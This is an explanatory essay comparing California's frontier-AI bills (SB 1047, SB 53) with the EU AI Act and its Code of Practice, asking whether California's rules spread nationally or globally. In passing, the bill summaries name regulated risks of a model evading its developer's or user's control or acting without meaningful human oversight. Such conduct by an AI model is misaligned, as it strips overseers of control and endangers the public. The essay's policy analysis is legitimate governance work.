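# The "Sacramento effect": whether California or the European Union sets the rules for frontier AI

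## Before 2024: how one government's rules come to bind firms everywhere

The "Sacramento effect" is the claim that California's technology laws set the rules for the whole United States and, in some versions, for the world. In 2024 and 2025, lawyers, lobbyists and policy writers argued over whether developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, would everywhere end up following California's rules or the European Union's AI Act, which many had expected to fill that role. People do not always mean the same thing by the phrase. California could set the standard for the United States without setting it for the world, and it could have influence abroad without displacing the EU.

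### From car exhaust to the Brussels effect

The political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995), and his central case was car exhaust. California pioneered tailpipe standards in the mid-1960s. Congress then preempted (overrode) state standards but exempted any state that had controls in place before March 30, 1966. Only California qualified (Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran, *Catalyzing Privacy Law*, 2021). In 1990 Congress raised the national standards to California's level and let California go further again. Other states could choose either standard, and in 1994 twelve eastern states asked to adopt California's.

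Vogel thought standards were most likely to rise in this way when the strict market is large, a higher body can harmonise the rules, and regulated firms ally with campaigners. Firms that already bear the cost of a strict rule have reason to want competitors elsewhere to bear it too.

In Vogel's story, other governments wrote rules like California's into their own statutes, which scholars call a de jure effect. In a de facto effect, firms follow one jurisdiction's rule even where no law requires it. Many later writers retold the car story as a de facto effect, in which General Motors builds every car to California's standard because two production lines cost too much. Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* that Vogel had not claimed this. As late as January 2020, California's motor vehicle department was telling buyers that many manufacturers still made cars that met the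 federal standard but not the state's. So the textbook example is mostly one of legislatures copying California with Congress's permission, and in 2019 the federal government formally withdrew California's own permission.

The theory of the de facto kind belongs to the law professor Anu Bradford, who set it out in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. Bradford gives five conditions, which Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, takes over for California:

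- **Market size.** Leaving the market must cost a firm more than obeying its rules.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The government needs the expertise to write workable rules, and the staff and penalties to enforce them.
- **Strict standards.** A rule weaker than what firms already meet elsewhere changes nothing.
- **Inelastic targets.** Whatever the rule regulates must be unable to move out of reach. Consumers mostly stay where they live; a registered office can go anywhere.
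- **Non-divisibility.** The firm cannot cheaply make one version for the strict market and another for the rest.

Arguments about AI depend mostly on the last condition, which people often state too loosely. Let D be the extra cost of keeping two versions, and C the extra cost of giving the strict version to customers whom the law does not protect. Cost alone pushes a firm towards one global version only if D is greater than C, so it is not enough to show that two versions would be expensive.

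### One model, several markets

Suppose a developer spends several hundred million dollars training one model and sells access to it in California, the EU and India. California then requires the model to refuse to help anyone build a biological weapon, and the developer trains it to do so. To sell a version without that restriction in India, the developer would have to split the project partway through and then test, host and update two models. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call such a split "early forking". The cost of maintaining two versions (D) is large here, while the cost of applying California's rule everywhere (C) is small because few Indian customers would pay for the missing ability. Testing requirements spread in the same way. Once the developer has tested its only model for dangerous capabilities, Indian customers use a tested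 model even if Indian law doesn't require the test.

Other duties are easy to confine to one jurisdiction. The developer can use location data to show a notice only to users in California, and can send a report only to the regulator that requires it. The developer can also stay out of a market, as some firms did when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. The *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers, and the Chinese company Yeelight disabled its internet-connected light bulbs in the EU.

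Some duties fall in between. Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs are usually separate software, so a developer can switch them on region by region. People in every country can read a safety document on a public website, but only the government that required it can punish the firm for failing to publish it.

Two strict governments can also bind the same developer at once. In Frankenreiter's analysis, if neither set of rules covers everything the other requires, the strictest standard is a combination of both. Siegmann and Anderljung likewise note that the EU can have an effect abroad without being the strictest on every point. California might therefore decide what a developer tests for while the EU decides what it documents.

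Bradford argues that a government's leverage over firms comes from their customers rather than their headquarters, because it can shut a product out of its market far more easily than it can police conduct abroad. On that view, California has leverage because of its 39 million people and an economy that Josephson puts at $3.6 trillion in early 2022, and the EU, with more than ten times the population, should have more. The presence of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in California would matter less, because companies can move.

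Headquarters still matter in two ways. A government may be unable to collect a fine from a firm with no assets on its territory, though within the United States the Constitution makes one state's court judgments enforceable in the others. A law can also apply to a firm because of where it is located. The GDPR covers data handling by businesses established in the EU even when their customers live elsewhere. A California law regulating training done in California would likewise affect the model's users worldwide, whether or not D exceeded C. This would be ordinary jurisdiction over a local company, and it would end if the company left.

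### The evidence from privacy law

Privacy is the closest precedent, because the EU and California both wrote broad laws on it. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and began to apply it in May 2018. California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018, and journalists called it "GDPR lite". Chander and colleagues compared the two laws and disagreed with that label. The GDPR forbids firms to process personal data without a legal justification, whereas the California act lets them collect it by default and gives consumers a right to opt out of its sale.

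They also found that at least seventeen other states considered or enacted broad privacy laws in 2018 and 2019, with drafts that borrowed heavily from California's. Connecticut's bill even copied the requirements for a toll-free telephone number and a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link. A North Dakota legislator took up the subject after watching a television programme about the GDPR, but the bill took its definitions from California's act. That act was probably easier to copy because it ran to about 25 pages, while the GDPR had 99 articles and 173 recitals.

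This is good evidence of where drafters look for a model, but weaker evidence that binding rules follow. Connecticut replaced its bill with a task force, North Dakota replaced its own with a study, and Nevada, one of the few states to enact anything, passed a much narrower law. Several bills in Congress were partly a backlash, meant to preempt state laws. Chander and colleagues also accept that the European Union drove privacy law in most other countries. About 142 countries had a broad privacy statute by 2020, typically modeled on the GDPR. The privacy precedent therefore supports the claim that California leads the United States but counts against the claim that it leads the world.

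All of that concerns de jure effects. Frankenreiter ran the most careful test of de facto effects, collecting the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were American and the rest served Germany and Britain. If running two privacy regimes cost too much, American sites with European customers should have given Americans the European rights as well.

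Firms mostly did not extend the changes in their European privacy policies to American users. Between April and July 2018, the average American policy grew by 16.7 percent and the average European policy by 59.6 percent. That gap might only reflect different kinds of website, so Frankenreiter also compared 67 services that had both an American and a European version. The European policies gained significantly more new text, and Amazon did not change its American policy.

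Longer policies need not mean stronger rights, so a second step scored 246 sites by hand on nine GDPR requirements:

| Sites and customers, October 2018 | Average score out of 9 |
|---|---|
| European sites, European customers | 6.13 |
| American sites, European customers | 2.98 |
| American sites, American customers | 1.23 |

Only 10 of the 150 American sites in this sample met more than half of the requirements for American users. Many described the new rights in a policy shown to everyone but granted them only to Europeans.

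Some firms did apply one standard worldwide, including four of the five biggest online services, and Frankenreiter asked why. If the cost theory were right, sites with many European visitors should have been the most likely to do this, and large sites the least likely, because they can spread the fixed cost of a second system over more users. Among the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies, the European share of visitors did not predict which ones treated everyone alike. Larger sites were more likely to do so, as were dating and adult sites, whose customers have obvious reasons to care about privacy. Reputation and a wish to head off American regulators fit this pattern better than cost does.

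Frontier AI developers are few, large and closely watched, so they resemble Google and Facebook more than the typical website, and the averages may understate what they would do. But a commitment that rests on reputation is easier to withdraw than one that rests on engineering. Airbnb, for example, offered deletion of personal data to all its users in 2018, then limited it to "certain jurisdictions" in January 2019. Frankenreiter's method also captures rights written into policies, which are easier to confine to one jurisdiction than changes to how a website works. Another study, by Christian Peukert and colleagues, found that sites cut their use of outside service providers even where the GDPR did not apply. A refusal trained into a model looks more like a change to how a website works than a right written into a policy. A confident claim that a law will spread because "companies won't build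 two versions" therefore needs to specify the duty in question, and a press release from one famous company is poor evidence for or against it.

Frankenreiter points out that firms may apply the strict rule everywhere to save money, even when they and their customers elsewhere would both have preferred the local one. That is a loss if the local rule reflects what people there want, but it may be a gain if business lobbying kept the rule weak, which is roughly how Bradford defends the Brussels effect.

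### Early forecasts for AI

Siegmann and Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to the AI Act in August 2022, when it was still a proposal, and expected parts of it to spread beyond the EU. The draft put its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. They thought a de facto effect was particularly likely for medical devices and some systems that manage workers, and less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional. They thought large general-purpose models might be affected too, although the draft did not class them as high-risk. They considered the US federal government unlikely to pass stricter laws than the EU, and mentioned a California effect on federal rules only in passing.

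Josephson took up that possibility and estimated how likely three kinds of California law were to spread in practice. Josephson gave rules on personal data used in training about an 80 percent chance, because developers cannot separate Californians' data from such vast collections, and the data go in so early that building a second model would be very expensive. Josephson also gave a California version of the EU's risk-based rules about an 80 percent chance.

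Josephson put rules triggered by training compute at only about 20 percent. Under such rules, a legal duty applies when training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations, called a compute threshold. Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate the number of operations before anyone knows what the model can do. Josephson worried about late forking, in which a developer could sell a less-trained snapshot of the model in the strict market and the finished model elsewhere. Josephson also saw little public will in California to regulate large models.

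These estimates are one writer's judgements, and the low one now looks the least accurate. The state legislature passed SB 1047, a compute-triggered bill, in 2024, so the political will existed. Late forking also looks less attractive to a frontier developer in practice than in theory, since it means offering customers in a rich market a visibly weaker product. The 80 percent estimate for data rules relied partly on the precedent of earlier privacy laws, which Frankenreiter's results weaken. Those results don't undermine the argument about unsortable training data.

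### The AI Act in brief

The Act the EU adopted in 2024 went further on general-purpose models than the draft. Every provider that places such a model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information to firms that build on the model. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these last two duties, unless the model carries what the Act calls "systemic risk".

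The Act places heavier duties on models with systemic risk, and it presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 3.6 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold but below the 10^26 that California's bills would use. Providers of models above the EU's threshold must run tests that include adversarial attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply.

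The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its bans on certain practices began to apply on February 2, 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models on August 2, 2025. Models already on the market got two more years to comply. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of these general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. The duties for high-risk uses start later.

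## 2024 to mid-2025: SB 1047 and the charge that California was legislating for the whole country

In late August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, but the bill had turned general worry about California's influence into an argument about specific clauses.

### What the bill would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set duties for "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. At half that price, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations without being covered. The bill let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027, but adjusted the dollar threshold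 only for inflation. A model made by fine-tuning (further training of an existing covered model) was also covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime.

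Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety and security protocol that described the tests for dangerous capabilities and the conditions for a shutdown. It had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before release, it had to run the tests and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

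The attorney general could sue for up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest covered model. Those penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer skipped an audit and no such harm or threat resulted, the attorney general could still ask a court to order compliance.

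The bill's reach outside California was less clear than either side admitted. It defined a developer as anyone who trains a covered model, and did not mention where the developer is based, where it trains or where it sells. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, assured a member of Congress that the duties applied to companies doing business in California, wherever they were located (Wiener (2024), *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, responding to similar assurances in its letter *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), said that the bill contained no such condition. Andreessen Horowitz was right about the wording, and the legislature's August amendments did not add the condition. A court would probably still have interpreted the bill as requiring some link to California.

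### Compared with the AI Act

*California's AI Act Vetoed*, a column in Communications of the ACM, found that SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act both called for safety protocols, testing before release and large fines. SB 1047 dealt mainly with developers, while the AI Act also regulates firms that deploy AI. The California bill covered a narrower set of harms than the Act, but it required a shutdown capability, which the Act does not.

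The columnist also wrote that the AI Act does not focus on model size. That is fair for the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, which apply to a small model as much as to a large one. It is wrong for general-purpose models, where the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations. Both laws used compute to pick out the most dangerous models, and the EU set its line ten times lower and without a cost test. Training compute was then growing about 4.1-fold a year, by a figure that Andreessen Horowitz quoted, so the tenfold gap amounted to roughly 20 months of growth. (The column also treats California's compute and cost tests as alternatives, when a model had to meet both.)

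The EU's AI Act would have covered more models than SB 1047, but SB 1047 would have required more for each model in some respects, notably a yearly outside audit. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) complained that some of the bill's mandates went further than the Act's.

### The veto

Newsom objected mostly to the threshold. He argued in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. This reasoning is much closer to that behind the EU AI Act's high-risk rules than to an argument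 for leaving developers alone.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 without conceding that the state had overreached. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted - especially absent federal action by Congress", provided it rested on evidence and science. He also rejected the claim that California had no role where AI touched national security. Kohler (2024) recounts in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that this claim was OpenAI's main argument for leaving the matter to Congress. An expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto shaped the state's next attempt at legislation.

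### The label and the argument behind it

The phrase "Sacramento effect" appeared in the libertarian magazine Reason between May 2024, when Colorado enacted its AI law, and the September veto. *AI Could Become the Next Victim of the 'Sacramento Effect'* described technology companies as caught between the EU and California, whose strict rules "effectively set de facto federal policy for the rest of the country". The article used the phrase only for California's influence within the United States and kept the older term, "Brussels effect", for global influence.

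Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used the pairing in his May 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*. He told members that American developers risked being squeezed between the two effects, which would slow them down in a race with China. He applied "Sacramento effect" to excessive state and local mandates in general, and pointed to more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in less than five months. Later that year, R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* made the same complaint under the name "California Effect".

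This argument combines two complaints. One is that developers face a patchwork if 50 states each write their own definitions. The other is that if every developer follows California, one state has written the rule for all of them. Both can happen at once, for different duties, but each needs its own evidence. A count of 1,000 bills, most of which would never pass, mainly supports the first.

The Sacramento effect occurs only if firms follow California's rule nationwide because treating Californians separately costs too much, and if they can't escape the rule by moving. It would be as harmful as the critics said only if the cost also fell on people who can't bear it, above all small firms.

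The claim that developers would comply nationwide is the strongest part of the argument about SB 1047. Reason's writer based it on California's 2018 privacy law, which was weak evidence because Frankenreiter found that many American websites gave European privacy rights only to Europeans. The bill itself was better evidence. Its main duties applied before training and before release, so a developer that secured and tested its one model for California would have done so for the rest of the country. The release ban also covered commercial or public use without limiting it to use in California, so a developer subject to the bill would have been legally required to obey it in other states, making its national reach more than "de facto".

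Opponents of the bill made conflicting claims about whether developers could escape it by leaving California. A writer at Reason held that developers mostly could not avoid a state's rules by moving model development elsewhere. *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the investors' trade body NVCA, warned that the bill would push developers to other states or countries. OpenAI also predicted departures. Wiener called that a "tired argument" because the bill would still apply to firms serving Californians, Fortune (2024) reported. The charge that California was setting policy for the nation largely depends on developers being unable to escape the bill by moving, and in that case the warning about an exodus loses most of its force.

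Andreessen Horowitz cited Tesla's move of its headquarters to Texas, Apple's plan for a large campus in North Carolina, and the loss of technology jobs in San Francisco and San Jose between 2022 and 2023. None of these examples isolates the effect of regulation, and Apple kept its headquarters in California. The firm's better example was that Apple and Meta had recently announced they would keep some AI models off their products in the EU. Withdrawing from a market does let a developer escape its rules, but withdrawing from the California market in 2024 would have meant giving up customers in what Wiener called the fifth largest economy in the world.

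**Small firms.** Thierer asked the subcommittee to picture an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage facing hundreds of sets of requirements. Other state bills might have affected that person, but SB 1047 would not have done so directly, because someone working in a garage would not be training a $100 million model. Andreessen Horowitz answered that some start-ups had raised more than $100 million and that rising compute would soon bring many more under the law. It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The models on its list had used the compute for their original training, for which the threshold was 10^26. The firm's letter also likened the bill to old export controls on "supercomputers" that would now cover a smartphone. The bill's cost test guards against this, because a training run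 of a given size is no longer covered once it becomes cheap enough.

The indirect burden is harder to dismiss. Many small firms and university researchers build on models whose developers publish the weights (the model's parameters). Kohler reports that the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that nobody would build on a model its developer might have to switch off. The legislature responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls. But a developer liable for what others did with its model might still have stopped publishing weights.

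The legislature also dropped criminal penalties for perjury and lowered the standard of care from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", which Kohler lists among the changes that disappointed some supporters. Andreessen Horowitz attacked the earlier draft in its letter of August 2, so the letter's warnings about criminal liability do not apply to the bill Newsom vetoed.

### The case for California acting first

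Supporters of the bill mostly agreed that it would have effects beyond California, but they did not see this as a fault. Wiener wrote that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law since computers used floppy disks, and that California had already stepped in on privacy, social media and net neutrality. In their view, the state's reach was useful because it gave everyone a safeguard that Washington had failed to provide. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation* describes California as uniquely placed to do this. Lawyers outside the two camps also expected national influence, writing on the blog Inside Global Tech that the bill, if signed, would become a "de facto standard" for American AI legislation alongside Colorado's law.

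*A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus 2024) adds a reason to think the bill would have imposed only modestly on other states. Most leading developers had already promised to test their models, first to the White House in 2023 and then to governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and American tort law requires them to take reasonable care. The bill would have made those promises enforceable. It also would not have applied where federal law preempted it, and Kohler reports that Wiener had said he would welcome strong federal legislation to preempt it.

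This doesn't fully answer the democratic objection. Voters in Ohio cannot remove a California state senator, and Congress's power to overrule California does little for them if Congress cannot agree on anything. Without a California law, though, the same gridlock would leave them with no rule at all. Whether that would be better than living under California's rule depends mainly on how likely one thinks the critical harms are, so a theory of federalism won't settle it.

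### Brussels in San Francisco

Critics also suspected that California was bringing European law into the United States. The EU opened an office in San Francisco in 2022 and sent Gerard de Graaf, a longtime Commission official, to run it. While the EU was still drafting the AI Act, Luke Hogg of the Foundation for American Innovation wrote of a "Brussels-Sacramento Axis" in the online magazine Pirate Wires. He reported that de Graaf's team was already meeting California legislators about aligning state law with the Act, and he took the similarity between the EU's and California's privacy laws as evidence of collusion.

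EU officials met openly with Californian lawmakers. Miller (2024), in *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation*, reported that the officials were working with lawmakers in California and other states, and that their office kept a map of the 43 states with AI bills. De Graaf and a deputy told CalMatters, in a story the Piedmont Exedra republished, that California could become the standard bearer for AI regulation in the United States. A transatlantic delegation to Sacramento urged Californian staff to visit Brussels and learn from the EU's experience, according to its hosts' account in the German Marshall Fund's *Unlocking the California Effect*. Kai Zenner, an aide in the European Parliament, told Euronews (2024) that SB 1047 would be "a big win for the EU" and would help to align rules worldwide.

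However, contact with European officials is weak evidence that they shaped SB 1047. Chander and colleagues had already found that the two privacy laws differ in their basic design. SB 1047 took its compute threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as Kohler notes, and its focus on catastrophic harm has little in common with the AI Act's long list of high-risk uses. Colorado's law, which did build on the EU's risk-based approach, fits Hogg's account much better. *Empires of Exceptionalism* (Lee-Makiyama and Lozano Rodriguez, 2024) drew nearly the opposite lesson from SB 1047, citing it to show that the EU's framework does not translate to other jurisdictions. European officials seem to have wanted a second large regulator with compatible rules, and California could become one without copying theirs.

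### May a state have this much reach?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have long held that this also limits what states can do, even where Congress has not acted. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Under it, a state generally may not favour its own businesses over those from other states. SB 1047 did not do this, since it treated developers in San Francisco and Seattle alike. But a neutral law can still fail under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

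Andreessen Horowitz based its argument on the *Pike* balancing test. It called the burdens of SB 1047 tremendous and the benefits to California "essentially nil", because building bioweapons and launching cyberattacks are already crimes. It added that a majority of the Supreme Court had reaffirmed the test in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

California voters banned the sale of pork from pigs bred in very tight confinement, wherever the farm was, and pork producers sued. Nearly all of California's pork comes from other states, so most of the cost fell on farmers who could not vote there. The Supreme Court justices agreed that no rule automatically forbids a state law because it has large practical effects elsewhere. Six of them would still weigh such a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, but two of those six thought the producers had not shown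 a substantial burden, so California won by five votes to four.

This is the strongest reply available to a defender of SB 1047. If California may change how farmers in Iowa house their pigs, it can presumably require a developer to test a model before selling it to Californians. The bill would also have benefited Californians more than the investors acknowledged. Californians would be among the casualties if someone released a pathogen, and criminal law usually punishes that person too late to prevent the harm, while the bill would have required the model's developer to take care beforehand.

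SB 1047 differed from the pork law in two ways. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, but a developer with only one model can't split it like that. This gives California its influence, but it is also a challenger's best evidence of burden. The pork law also governed only sales in California, while SB 1047, read literally, would have forbidden a Texas firm with no Californian customers to release a risky model in Texas. The Court in *Ross* left room to strike down laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. The lack of a clause about doing business in California was therefore a more serious legal weakness than the burdens Andreessen Horowitz spent most of its letter on, though adding a sentence would have easily fixed it.

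### Congress tries to stop the states

Critics who doubted that the courts would help them turned to Congress, which can override state law even when the state has acted within its powers. Thierer and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier had called for preemption in a May 2025 article in *Lawfare*. That month House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill. Thierer's testimony mostly defended the moratorium, which he called a "learning period" and compared to the 1998 law that stopped states from imposing special taxes on internet access. Under it, states could still have enforced general laws on consumer protection, civil rights and defective products, and could have passed new ones that did not single out AI.

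Some Democratic governors shared the worry. Thierer quoted Connecticut's Ned Lamont on the danger of "a patchwork quilt of regulations" and noted that Colorado's Jared Polis, who had signed that state's AI law, now supported a federal moratorium. The House passed the budget bill with the moratorium included, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025. The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests, because a compromise had collapsed shortly before the vote and the moratorium's backers joined the majority. The vote left California free to legislate again.

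R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* counted almost 50 AI bills pending in Sacramento when legislators returned in August. A September Carnegie Endowment study of preemption nevertheless found no outlier state about to set national policy for AI as a whole. That is a good answer to the charge that Sacramento governs everything from hiring software to chatbots, but not to the narrower charge that it sets national rules for frontier models, since only a handful of companies train those models and nearly all of them do business in California.

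## June 2025 to January 2026: SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice compared

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three scholars to advise the state on AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had criticised the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote up the group's advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published on June 17, 2025.

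The California Report on Frontier AI Policy took no side on any bill. Its eight principles would, in effect, let developers work out how to make models safe but require them to show what they have done. The report recommended that the state protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, collect reports of harm after release, and require developers to disclose how they test and secure their models. It also advised the state to expect any threshold to go out of date.

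Newsom had demanded evidence, and the group argued that a state can have evidence of a danger before a disaster happens. For example, people can know that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. The group also listed what had changed since the veto: OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them.

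The group wrote that California's governance could set "a trailblazing example with worldwide impact". It also wanted California to align its rules with those of other governments, because the EU, Britain and China were starting to set global standards and a patchwork of rules would burden developers. These aims are in tension, because a state that aligns with an existing standard is following another government's example. The EU had such a standard ready within a month.

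### The Code and who signed it

The European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on July 10, 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), is for the few providers whose models carry systemic risk.

A developer that signs this chapter writes a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits severe risks. The framework must state how much risk the developer will accept, which safeguards it will add as risk rises, and when it expects its models to reach the next risk level. Before releasing a model, the developer identifies the risks, works out how each could come about, tests the model, and compares the estimated risk with its own limits. If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again.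 It must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

Developers send most of their documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They send it the full framework within five business days of approving it, and normally a full report on each model by the day of release. They publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

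Some 26 companies signed the code at first, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. Many of the other signatories probably have no model that the safety chapter covers. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

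Elon Musk's xAI announced at the end of July that it would sign only the Code's Safety and Security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025)). It must therefore find another way to show that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the Code.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Kodama and Chen (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that a developer outside the Code must show the Commission how its own measures satisfy the law. One way is to list how those measures fall short of the Code's, so the Code can serve as the benchmark even for Meta. Developers that refuse to sign can also expect more requests for information. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial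 signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation is overstated, although these extra demands do give companies a reason to sign.

### OpenAI asks California to accept the Code

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom on August 11, 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP", meaning the Code of Practice. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test its models for abilities relevant to national security.

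Lehane's best argument was that some tests for weapons-related abilities need classified information and specialists that a state government doesn't have. He also argued that inconsistent rules would burden American companies while Chinese companies ignored state law.

The request was a change of course for OpenAI, which had long wanted Congress to override the states. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025) linked the shift to the collapse of the federal moratorium that July. The article also noted that OpenAI had earlier lobbied to weaken the Code it was now recommending.

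If California had agreed, its standard would have come from the EU. If the EU had later relaxed the Code, California's requirements for signatories would have loosened too, without a vote by the state legislature. Lehane also asked for companies to get credit for signing the Code rather than for complying with it, so California's attorney general would have had little to enforce against a company that signed and then violated it.

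But a developer with a federal agreement would not have needed the Code. CAISI's tests cover a much narrower set of questions than the Code, so many developers would presumably have found a federal agreement easier. The proposal would have given the EU influence only over developers that preferred the Code despite its greater demands.

*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a blog post (nomadsvagabonds, 2025), accused OpenAI of presenting substitution as harmonisation. Two governments can harmonise their definitions and forms while each keeps the power to enforce its own law, but OpenAI wanted one set of obligations to replace the other. The post puts words in quotation marks that are not in Lehane's letter, but this distinction fits what he asked for. The post's other main objection was that the Code mostly informs regulators, while SB 53 would inform the public. That is right about frameworks and model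 reports but less true of incidents, since SB 53 keeps individual incident reports out of public records and provides for only anonymised annual summaries.

Complying with the EU's rules does not count as complying with SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29. Complying with federal rules can count for incident reporting, but not for the duties to publish. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as California's, and developers may then follow that standard instead. A developer that chooses to do so and fails to meet the federal standard violates California law.

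OpenAI did get some practical relief. A developer may put the required information about a model in a longer document that it publishes anyway, and it can write one framework for both governments.

### What SB 53 requires

As enacted, SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning is therefore covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

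SB 53's heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because the threshold is based on revenue rather than investment, a start-up that has raised billions but sells little is exempt from them.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights, uses outside evaluators and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) stress in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the company chooses its methods and is then legally bound to follow them. The developer may weaken its framework later if it publishes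 the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must generally describe and justify what they remove. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models.

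SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months.

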